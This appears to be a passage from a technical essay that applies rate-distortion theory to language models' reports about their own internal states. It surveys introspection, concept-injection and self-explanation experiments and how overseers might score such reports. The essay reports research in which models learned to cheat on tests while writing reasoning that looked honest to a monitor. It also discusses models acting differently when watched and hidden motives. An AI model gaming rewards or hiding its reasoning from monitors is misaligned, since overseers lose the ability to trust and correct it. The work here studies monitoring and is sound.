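In a test on self-reports, eighteen models made yes-or-no judgements about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two features. Access to the explanations reduced prediction errors by 11 to 37 per cent. NSG was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with a model's own explanations than with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. This suggests that some of the benefit, but less than half, came from information a model has about itself.

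Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with both people and language models as readers. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system in which an AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum` in 26 of 30 responses. The function's misleading parameter names, `max` and `min`, had caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent renamed them `a` and `b`.

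The researchers drew claims with known answers from thousands of such experiments. Each claim was that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15.

A predictor model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder that listed the active features. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a true claim receives a higher probability than a false one, for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

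| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. More tool calls, more token positions and better tool prompts didn't help. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B.

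The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Of 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly named the cause for only three. Weaker hints were common but mostly repeated what the transcript already showed.

Some hints were misleading. When Gemma was asked about streamers' goals on the video platform Twitch, it looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

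This seems to conflict with the auditing games, in which NLAs helped agents discover a hidden motive. Karvonen and colleagues explain that training a model to have a hidden quirk leaves unusual content in its activations, which an auditor can spot because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. Ordinary behaviour is typically caused by something in the prompt, and the missing information is how the model responds to it, which may exist only in the weights. Bazzani and Mossing cite the same result to explain their NLAs' flat scores on misleading hints.

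The positive result for self-reports and the negative one for descriptions are compatible, because the tasks and predictors were different. Mayne and colleagues used short lists of features, with predictors that were not the strongest available. Karvonen and colleagues used messy real conversations, with some of the best predictors. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because many of the specific predictions in them were wrong.

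They also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer yes-or-no claims about their own behaviour. Both improved greatly and approached or matched Opus, but each model predicted the other just as well after training on the same data. A model's good predictions about itself therefore don't have to come from reading its own state.

A high score on one kind of change may not carry over to others. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that helps a reader predict the models' answers. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 percentage points on prompts with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

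Anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, without a report. Karvonen and colleagues treat their test as a proxy for questions that edits cannot cleanly answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested caused some behaviour. Two different states can also produce the same behaviour under every edit that researchers try. For example, a model that is honest by disposition and one that is honest because it thinks someone is watching will behave the same unless an edit removes the apparent observer.

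### A probability for a named danger

If an overseer already knows which fact matters, the distortion measure can refer to that fact directly. Let $V$ be a yes-or-no variable for whether the model's state contains something concerning, such as an intention to deceive the user. Courtade and Weissman (2011), in *Multiterminal Source Coding under Logarithmic Loss*, have the reader give a probability for each possible value instead of a single guess. If the reader gives the true value $v$ a probability of $q(v)$, the penalty is

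$$d(v, q) = \log_2 \frac{1}{q(v)}.$$

Logarithmic loss gives a reader a penalty of 1 bit for assigning the truth a probability of one half, and about 10 bits for assigning it one in a thousand. Courtade and Weissman show that the average penalty can't be lower than $H(V \mid R)$, the uncertainty about $V$ that remains after the report $R$. The reader reaches this minimum by giving the correct probabilities for $V$ given $R$. A good report under this loss therefore leaves its reader as certain as possible about $V$ and includes no other information.

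The writer of a report sees the state $h$ and has to extract what it reveals about $V$. The best trade-off between the length of the report and its relevance minimises

$$I(h; R) - \beta\, I(R; V).$$

Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced this in 2000 as the information bottleneck. The first term is how much the report reveals about the state as a whole, the second is how much it reveals about the chosen variable, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the best report is empty. As $\beta$ grows, the report keeps more of what the state reveals about $V$. *A Generalization of Blahut-Arimoto Algorithm to Compute Rate-Distortion Regions* (2017) describes the bottleneck as essentially a rate-distortion problem with logarithmic loss. $V$ can also be a long list of facts, such as the answers to an overseer's 50 questions.

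Suppose the concerning state occurs in 1 per cent of conversations. The entropy of $V$ is then

$$-0.01 \log_2 0.01 - 0.99 \log_2 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits.}$$

If there is something to report in 1 per cent of cases, a report that always reads "nothing to report" is wrong only in those cases, and its rate is zero. If the distortion measure were the share of errors, and the overseer accepted 1 per cent, no report could meet that limit at a lower rate.

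Logarithmic loss is stricter, and under it false reassurance is worse than no report. A reader who ignores the empty report and gives danger a probability of 1 per cent has a loss of 6.6 bits in each concerning case and 0.014 in each ordinary one, which averages 0.08 over all cases. A reader who believes the report and gives danger a probability of one in a million has a loss of about 20 bits in each concerning case, which raises the average to 0.2.

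Even a perfect report of the danger reduces the average loss by only 0.08 bits. If the overseer also wants to know whether the user writes formally, and half of users do, a report of the writing style reduces the loss by 1 bit, about 12 times as much. It also takes about 12 times as many bits to encode, so with this measure a writer short of space has no reason to put the danger first. Logarithmic loss is better than squared error here because it doesn't depend on how faint the signal is in the vector, but it weights every bit about the named variables equally.

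Log loss suits a report that comes in stages. *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) proves that, for a large class of sources, a coarse description followed by further detail needs no more bits in total than a single detailed one, as long as log loss is the distortion measure for the coarse description. An overseer could then read a short summary of every conversation and ask for details on a few, though the theorem assumes ideal codes for long runs of cases.

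To measure the loss, researchers need conversations in which they know $V$. They can then ask the reader for a probability with and without the report and compare the average penalties. $V$ is hard to know when it concerns beliefs or intentions, because researchers usually know what a model believes or intends only when they have trained it to have that belief or intention.

A language model's hidden states are themselves something like a lossy compression of the text it has read. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, treat pre-training as compressing the preceding text while preserving information about the following text. They estimate that models from several families end up close to the best possible trade-off between the two. If so, a fact that matters to an overseer but doesn't help predict text may be hard to find even in the hidden states.

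That inference depends on how they measured information. They sorted vectors into soft categories by direction and mostly identified the surrounding text by single tokens. But the injectivity theorem implies that the exact vector loses no information about the text. In earlier studies of small networks, researchers also disputed whether compression is a general feature of learning.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

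An overseer has to do something with a report, and the consequences of different mistakes are rarely equal. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases that are concerning, $m$ the share of those that the report misses, and $f$ the share of ordinary cases that set off a false alarm. The average cost is

$$C = \pi\, m\, c_{\text{miss}} + (1 - \pi)\, f\, c_{\text{false}}.$$

In the same example, suppose the loss is 1,000 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. The table compares two empty reports with two invented ones that contain some information.

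| Report | Concerning cases missed | Ordinary cases flagged | Error rate | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "nothing to report" | 100% | 0% | 1% | 10 |
| Always an alarm | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Moderately accurate | 20% | 5% | 5.2% | 2.05 |
| More accurate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.55 |

Silence has the lowest error rate of the four options and constant alarm has by far the highest, but constant alarm leads to only a tenth of the loss that silence does. It also leads to less loss than acting on the moderately accurate report, even though that report catches four-fifths of the concerning cases.

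An overseer should act whenever the expected cost of a miss exceeds that of a false alarm. With these costs, the threshold is a probability of danger of $1/1{,}001$, or about 0.1 per cent. After an all-clear from the moderately accurate report, the probability is still 0.2 per cent, so a rational overseer would act anyway. The report conveys 0.027 bits about $V$, a third of the total, but never changes the decision. It therefore improves the score under logarithmic loss but not under a cost-based measure.

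When some errors are worse than others, a good report therefore has to give evidence strong enough to change what the overseer does. If misses are much worse than false alarms, most of the report's value lies in reliably ruling out danger. This can take very few bits. A writer who knows $V$ could halve the expected loss from always raising the alarm by clearing half of the ordinary cases at random and none of the concerning ones, and the bound for that is about 0.01 bits per case.

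The interpretation of the test by Karvonen and colleagues also depends on how bad each kind of error is. With access to an NLA, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent where the edit mattered and rose from 74 to 81 per cent where it didn't. If both kinds of error are equally bad and both kinds of edit are equally common, these changes nearly cancel. If overlooking a real cause were ten times as bad as imagining a false one, the total harm would rise by about 30 per cent.

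Self-reports can also err mostly in one direction. When Karvonen and colleagues asked models whether removing a hint would change their answer, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no. Qwen3-8B therefore rarely misses a real influence and Qwen3.5-397B rarely raises a false alarm, but an overseer learns little from either model's reports because they are nearly always the same.

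This measure requires the two error rates, the share of concerning cases, and a penalty for each type of error. The result can depend entirely on the penalties. If the penalty for a false alarm were more than about 10 instead of 1, never raising an alarm would give a lower total penalty than always raising one. The formula also gives every alarm the same penalty, but people who get an alarm for every conversation may stop reading them and then miss every real case.

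### Guarantees for rare cases

Because an average can hide rare failures, one alternative is to limit the largest distortion that can ever occur. A less strict version limits the probability that the distortion exceeds some level $D$:

$$\Pr\left[d(X, \hat{X}) > D\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

A good report under this rule is acceptable in nearly every case, even if that makes it less precise in typical ones. Kostina and Verdú (2011), in *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime*, call this a stronger criterion than the average and estimate how many extra bits it requires. When an encoder compresses $n$ independent items together, the rate per item is approximately

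$$R(D) + \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\, Q^{-1}(\varepsilon).$$

Here $s$ measures how much the number of bits needed varies from item to item. $Q^{-1}(\varepsilon)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. It is 2.3 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent and 4.8 when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. *Third-Order Asymptotics for Fixed-Length Lossy Compression of Discrete Memoryless Sources* (2026) continues this work with finer approximations.

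The equal-variance Gaussian source considered earlier needed about 3,100 bits for an FVE of 0.70. The formula adds about 140 bits to guarantee that accuracy for 99 per cent of states, or about 290 to guarantee it for all but one in a million. The increase is small because the states of this source are all about equally hard to describe. Real conversations vary in how hard they are to describe, and the dangerous ones may be unlike anything the encoder was designed for.

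Applied carelessly, the rule allows the failure it should prevent. In the 1 per cent example, a limit of "wrong in at most 1 per cent of cases" permits a report that never mentions danger. The overseer must instead set the limit *within* the concerning cases, for example by requiring the report to miss at most 5 per cent of them. A report that always warns of danger would meet that limit, so the overseer must also limit false alarms. If both limits are 5 per cent, the minimum rate is about 0.04 bits per case, half the entropy of $V$.

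A strict worst-case rule is too coarse to compare imperfect reports. Constant silence and the more accurate report in the table both have a worst-case penalty of 1,000, because both can miss a concerning case. Constant alarm has a worst-case penalty of 1, so the rule ranks it above any report that could miss such a case.

The self-explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested improved prediction on average for all 18 models, but between 5 and 15 per cent of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues warn that their average-case score may not be enough where safety depends on the worst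 case.

Checking a guarantee takes many examples of the rare state. An overseer who sees no misses in 300 concerning cases can be about 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. If such cases make up 1 per cent of conversations, finding 300 of them means examining about 30,000 conversations and determining whether each one is concerning. Artificial test cases are easier to obtain, but a guarantee based on them holds only if real cases are similar.

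### True accounts and close rivals

To test whether a report does more than identify its state, researchers can offer a true account of the state alongside false ones and check which scores higher. Denamganaï defines the score for a true account $c_0$ and $K$ false rivals $c_1, \ldots, c_K$ as the share of rivals that the true account beats, averaged over states:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{s(c_0; h) > s(c_k; h)\}\right].$$

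The listener's score for an account is $s$, and guessing gives a score of 0.5. The distortion can be defined as $1 - s$. A good account keeps the details that separate the truth from its nearest alternatives. For example, it would distinguish a belief that the conversation is a test from a mere impression that the prompt looks artificial.

Denamganaï tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on activations from real user conversations. The listener was the NLA's own reconstructor, which turned each account into a vector and scored it by its closeness to the true activation. The true account scored higher than accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions with a single claim changed in only 60.2 per cent of comparisons, over 35 conversations. The 95 per cent interval runs from 47.1 to 72.8 per cent, so this second result is compatible with guessing.

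Making a single claim false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The listener was therefore more sensitive to harmless rewording than to a false claim.

Private conventions between the verbaliser and the reconstructor don't seem to explain the result, because the reconstructor performed almost as well on paraphrases written by a model outside the pair. A more likely cause is that training compares each reconstruction with a single target and never requires a description to rule anything out. Denamganaï suggests adding a training term that rewards the NLA for ranking true descriptions above similar false ones.

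The experiment has several limits:

- It covered one NLA and few conversations, and only about half of the attempted single-claim changes altered the meaning, according to the model that checked them.
- The "true" account was the NLA's own description, which Denamganaï assumed to be true. Other NLAs for the same model made mostly false claims. Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would push the score towards 50 per cent.
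- The listener may have wasted information. On a related task with reworded descriptions, a small trained probe on the reconstructor's output scored 0.90, compared with 0.53 for the listener's own score. Nobody has yet tried the probe on false rivals.
- All the changed claims concerned the text of the conversation. A monitor with the transcript might have identified the true account easily, but Denamganaï didn't run that comparison. The test says nothing direct about claims on what the model intends or plans.

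So the 60.2 per cent figure is better evidence about this way of reading an NLA than about how much truth the descriptions contain. The contrast with 320 out of 320 still shows that identifying a state is far too easy a test.

The measure also depends on the choice of rivals, because any report looks accurate if they are too different, and even a good report looks bad if they are near-synonyms. It penalises confusing "trademark" with "copyright" as much as confusing "helpful" with "deceptive". And if vague accounts count as true, a report such as "the model is processing text" can succeed even though it is true of every state.

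### Who chooses what counts

The table sets out the six measures by what they reward and how they can go wrong.

| Distortion measure | A good report keeps | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence of output probabilities | Whatever affects the next words | Put the reconstructed state into the model and compare outputs | Gives little weight to rare actions and none to dormant content |
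| Error in predicting behaviour | What the behaviour depends on | Edit the prompt, run the model and compare with the prediction | Covers only the changes that someone tries |
| Logarithmic loss on a named variable | Evidence about that variable | Ask the reader for probabilities in cases with known answers | Treats all bits as equally important |
| Unequal costs | Evidence strong enough to change a decision | Combine error rates, base rate and costs | The costs may be arbitrary |
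| Worst case, or a limit on failures | Acceptable accuracy in nearly every case | Test many examples of the rare case | Needs a great deal of data and can favour constant alarm |
| Telling true accounts from close rivals | Details that rule out similar falsehoods | Rank matched true and false accounts | Depends on the rivals and needs known truths |

No theorem determines which of these measures to use. Charalambous and colleagues use the objective that sender and receiver share as the standard, but the people affected by a model's report may not share one. False alarms cause delays and waste staff time for a developer, while users or the public may bear much of the harm from a miss. If the developer alone decides how to weigh these errors, the optimal report may warn too rarely for everyone else. A model with its own aims could also prefer a different trade-off from any of them.

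Publishing the variables and the penalty for each kind of error would at least let outsiders check how much the conclusion depends on them. In the 1 per cent example, they would see that always raising the alarm does better than never raising it only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

The choice of variables is harder to correct than the choice of penalties. Under logarithmic loss or a penalty table, a report can omit a danger that nobody assigned a variable and still get a perfect score. Prediction tests and rival accounts have a similar gap, because a person or program has to propose the edit or the rival account. Output divergence doesn't need a list of dangers, but it misses dangers that have not yet affected the output.

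Karvonen and colleagues offer some evidence that naming a possible cause is the easier part. They described four odd behaviours that researchers had explained using NLAs to two older Claude models, leaving out the causes. For each behaviour, the published explanation was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. They conclude that telling good hypotheses from bad ones is an important skill to improve. However, somebody had already noticed all four behaviours, and a danger that has not yet produced any odd behaviour gives researchers nothing to describe to the model.

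## Testing a model's own report and locating the loss

A distortion measure scores a report but doesn't show why information is missing from it. The hidden state may never have contained the information, the model may have been unable to put it into words, or the reader may have misunderstood the words. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what the state contains, and the surest way is to put the content there themselves.

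### A test with a known answer

A full test has five steps:

1. Fix the true answer by construction. For example, add the vector for one of eight concepts, chosen at random, to the model's activations, and on some trials add nothing.
2. Ask the model about it, always from the same point in the conversation. Use an open question, such as whether it notices anything unusual, and also a direct one that lists the options.
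3. Vary the permitted length, say from 20 tokens to 500. Have the same reader turn each report into a probability for each option, and plot the average penalty against length.
4. Train a probe on the activations to estimate how much a simple reader of the state could recover.
5. Have another reader guess from the transcript alone. A report that does no better than this reader has added nothing.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. In one experiment, the labels described how strongly a model held to a remembered fact when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma-3-27B predicted 48 per cent of these labels correctly, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. A linear probe given only the embeddings of two names from each question got 57 per cent right,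 so the model's score is not evidence that it inspected its own state.

If eight concepts are equally likely and the transcript reveals nothing, a reader's logarithmic loss is 3 bits. The figures in this table are invented, but they show the pattern each kind of loss would produce on its own.

| Cause of the loss | Probe | Open report, 20 tokens | Open report, 500 tokens | Direct question | 500 tokens, reader trained on such reports |
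|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state lacks the content | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The model can't access it | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The model leaves it unsaid | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The model states it wrongly | 0.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| The reader misreads it | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

The 5.4 bits are the penalty for a reader who gives the named concept a probability of 90 per cent when the model is only guessing. A trained reader learns to ignore such reports and returns to 3 bits. If the false statements varied regularly with the truth, as private codes do, the trained reader would get below 3 bits, and the case would belong in the last row.

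A linear probe can miss content that the state holds in a more complicated form, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the content is absent. If the state contains only a noisy record of a fact, as in indirect source coding, even the best report of that fact will have some error. A model that refuses to reveal something when asked directly produces the same pattern of results as one that can't access it. To distinguish the two, researchers have to change the model's incentive to stay silent, or train it to report and measure how quickly it learns.

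### Planting a concept

The best-known experiment of this kind is concept injection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made a vector for each of 50 random words. To do this, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when a prompt asked about the word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added one of the vectors, and asked whether the model detected a thought and what it was about.

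A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported a thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. The requirement about order excludes cases in which the model infers the injection from its own odd output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, and injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often.

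Picking out one of 50 concepts takes 5.6 bits. If the failed answers revealed nothing about the concept, the answers conveyed about 1.1 of those bits on average. But a failed answer could still name the concept. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The model's answers also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

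Lindsey also ran a test without asking the model about injected thoughts. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, and the model then called the reply an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations.

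In later experiments, models were much better at detecting an injection than at identifying the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54 per cent of usable answers but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 32 and 13 per cent. "Apple" accounted for 75 per cent of the wrong concepts Qwen named.

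A model that correctly names an injected concept may not be introspecting, because adding the concept's vector makes the model more likely to say the word in any context. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) measured this effect separately in models that process both images and text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61 per cent of injections and never reported one when there was none. If half of all trials had an injection, these answers would convey 0.4 bits about whether one had occurred. But the model named the concept in only 3.3 per cent of trials, compared with 8.7 per cent when the researchers injected it without asking about thoughts.

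Even detection has simpler explanations. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that an injection can make small models more likely to answer "yes" in general, even to questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Lederman and Mahowald found little of this bias in their large models, but at many layers those models were just as likely to say that a *different* model had received an injection.

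Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection into their activations from a strange prompt. In a "gaslight" condition, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these trials as injections. Llama did little better than chance even when "textual manipulation" was one of the options. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be noticing that something is irregular, so detecting injections doesn't by itself show that a model can introspect, though they don't claim that these models can't.

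*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an anomaly does count as introspective access, if the report depends on the internal change through an internal route and doesn't just translate the change into an answer. For an overseer, whether this counts as introspective access matters less than how much the report conveys. A report that something is unusual conveys at most 1 bit, so the overseer still has to find out what the anomaly is.

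### Lost between the state and the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, traced how information about an injected concept travels through a model. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model whether one had occurred. The model could answer correctly only by attending to cached keys and values from the earlier text. By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included an explanation of how a transformer could access its earlier states, the probability was 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without one.

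They also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, which takes 3.17 bits to identify. The model's answer probabilities carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept by default, 1.05 with the explanation, and 1.66 with the best of 24 prompts. These figures come from applying the output matrix to the hidden state at a late layer. The signal weakened in the last few layers, so a sampled answer would convey less. The same explanation made Llama-3.3-70B worse at detecting injections, so it is not a reliable way to phrase the question.

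The fullest set of controls is in Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tested eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the residual stream at one layer while a model processed an ordinary benchmark question, then asked whether anything had changed. The comparisons included trials with no change, random changes, a reader with only the visible text, and a probe. (In the main experiment, that reader saw just the prompt, because the model hadn't written anything yet.)

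Ferrara tested two models most thoroughly, and in 11,216 pairs of trials their answers distinguished real changes from no change with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Probes on the same layer were right 95.8 per cent of the time for one model and 75 per cent for the other, and probes on later layers made no errors on 48 test cases. After some fine-tuning, one of the models answered all 200 new trials about such changes correctly. The hidden state therefore contained information that the model did not report by default but could learn to report.

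This matches the pattern in the table for content the model can't access. However, the changes had no meaning a model could name, and the models were less capable than the ones Lindsey tested. Qwen2.5-7B was a partial exception. It always answered that nothing had changed, but it gave a lower confidence when something had, and this confidence separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.647.

A model leaves some content out of its answer because nobody asked for it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces a method that ranks phrases by how well they match an activation. The researchers compared a consistent logic puzzle with a version that contained a contradiction. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both, but on the contradictory version its activations matched the phrase "contradiction between the statements". The researchers would have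 had to ask about the contradiction directly to find out whether the model could have reported it.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Injected vectors are unnatural, so other researchers train a model to have a preference and ask the model to describe it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data included the resulting choices but not the weights.

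The researchers used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature. The stated weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had no access to the new preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result.

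If we treat the weights as Gaussian, a correlation of $r$ corresponds to

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-r^2) \text{ bits}$$

per weight, or about 0.25 bits for GPT-4o. A whole number between −100 and 100 has room for 7.6 bits. The reports therefore had far more room than they used, and longer ones would probably not have helped.

Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, or nearly 0.6 bits per weight. The models also got better at describing preferences that hadn't been trained into them, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning a preference may also teach a model to describe it correctly.

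*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models to find out what changes inside them. After 1,000 training steps, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reports.

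The likely cause is where the model stored the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer and found that the later version held its preferences five or six layers earlier. They suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use information only if it is available early enough. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports markedly more accurate than training all of them.

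Without reading the reports, the researchers could also tell which models reported accurately. In 32 pairs of models, they measured which trained components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two averaged 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones. A test like this might help assess reports about properties whose true value nobody knows, although it has so far worked only on planted preferences.

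### Two ways a monitor can go wrong

In most of these experiments the answer was a word or a number, so there was little to misread. Reader error matters more with a chain of thought, which is long and was not written as an explanation. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, consider a monitor that is given the prompt $X$ and the chain of thought $Z$ and must predict a property $Y$ of the model's output $O$, such as whether its code cheats on a test.

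They prove that an ideal monitor's accuracy exceeds that of one with only the prompt by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)},$$

with the information in nats. If the chain of thought adds 0.02 nats about cheating, or about 0.03 bits, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. A real monitor falls short of the ideal one for two reasons:

- The *information gap* is the error in predicting the output from the reasoning. For example, a monitor may not know that a certain harmless-looking phrase usually comes before hard-coded answers.
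- The *elicitation error* is the error in judging the output. A monitor might foresee exactly what code the model will write and still not recognise it as cheating.

The information gap and the elicitation error are both forms of misreading, but they have different remedies. Using the model as its own monitor removes the information gap, because the model can predict its own outputs. The elicitation error remains, and Anwar and colleagues expect it to be the larger of the two for current models.

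They also designed a training reward that makes the reasoning more informative. The model answers each prompt 16 times, and each answer $o_i$ with reasoning $z_i$ earns

$$\log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average of 0.2 over all 16 chains, the reward is 2 bits before scaling. The reward doesn't require anyone to label cheating.

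Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on 7-billion-parameter models in three settings that allowed cheating. In a programming task, a solution needed to pass only two visible tests. In a mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct. In the third, the model had to translate a mathematical statement into formal language, and any version that compiled earned the reward. When the models also earned a reward for looking honest to a monitor, they learned to cheat while giving reasoning that looked genuine. In the mathematics and translation tasks, this happened even without that extra reward.

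With the new reward, the model stopped cheating in the programming task and never started in the mathematics task. In the translation task it cheated less but didn't stop. Another model rated from 0 to 4 how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the answer. Adding the new reward to training on the task and the monitor raised this score from 1.7 to 2.6 for programming and from 1.0 to 2.5 for translation, but hardly changed it for mathematics.

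A model could try to raise this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. When a prompt told a larger model that the grader favoured predictable answers, the share of chains containing the answer at least twice rose from 4 to 55 per cent, but the estimated information rose only slightly. A more serious limit for self-reports is that the reward concerns the output, so it gives the model no reason to mention a belief or suspicion that doesn't affect the answer. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis covers properties such as situational awareness.

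### Why a report may invent details

Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli offered a possible explanation for invented details in *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019), although they were writing about images. Heavy compression under squared error tends to produce a blurred picture, because blur is the safest guess. Blau and Michaeli added the requirement that reconstructions should look like real originals:

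$$R(D,P) = \min I(X;\hat{X}) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})] \le D, \;\; \delta(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \le P.$$

Here $\delta$ measures how much the overall distribution of reconstructions differs from that of originals. At $P = 0$, nobody could tell a collection of reconstructions from a collection of originals. Adding this limit on $\delta$ can raise the minimum error at a given rate but never lower it. For squared error, Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism ($P = 0$) at most doubles that minimum.

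A single Gaussian number with variance 1 shows when realism is expensive.

| Bits | Lowest squared error | Lowest squared error with perfect realism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

With no bits, the best guess is always the mean, but a realistic decoder has to draw a random number from the bell curve, which doubles the error. With one bit, the difference in error between the two is small.

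Applying this to self-reports is an interpretation, not something Blau and Michaeli proved. A vague report, such as "something seems unusual", corresponds to a blurred picture. If training or the question requires a specific, fluent answer, a model that has little information about its state must invent the missing details. On this view, the model should invent most when it has least access to its state. The natural language autoencoders show the same trade-off, since penalising their false claims throughout training made their descriptions vague.

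The theory doesn't fit the injection experiments exactly. Perfect realism would require the wrong guesses to be as varied as the injected concepts, but Qwen said "apple" three times out of four. Its guesses resembled plausible answers to the question rather than random draws from the injected concepts.

### Why a report may omit what the model knows

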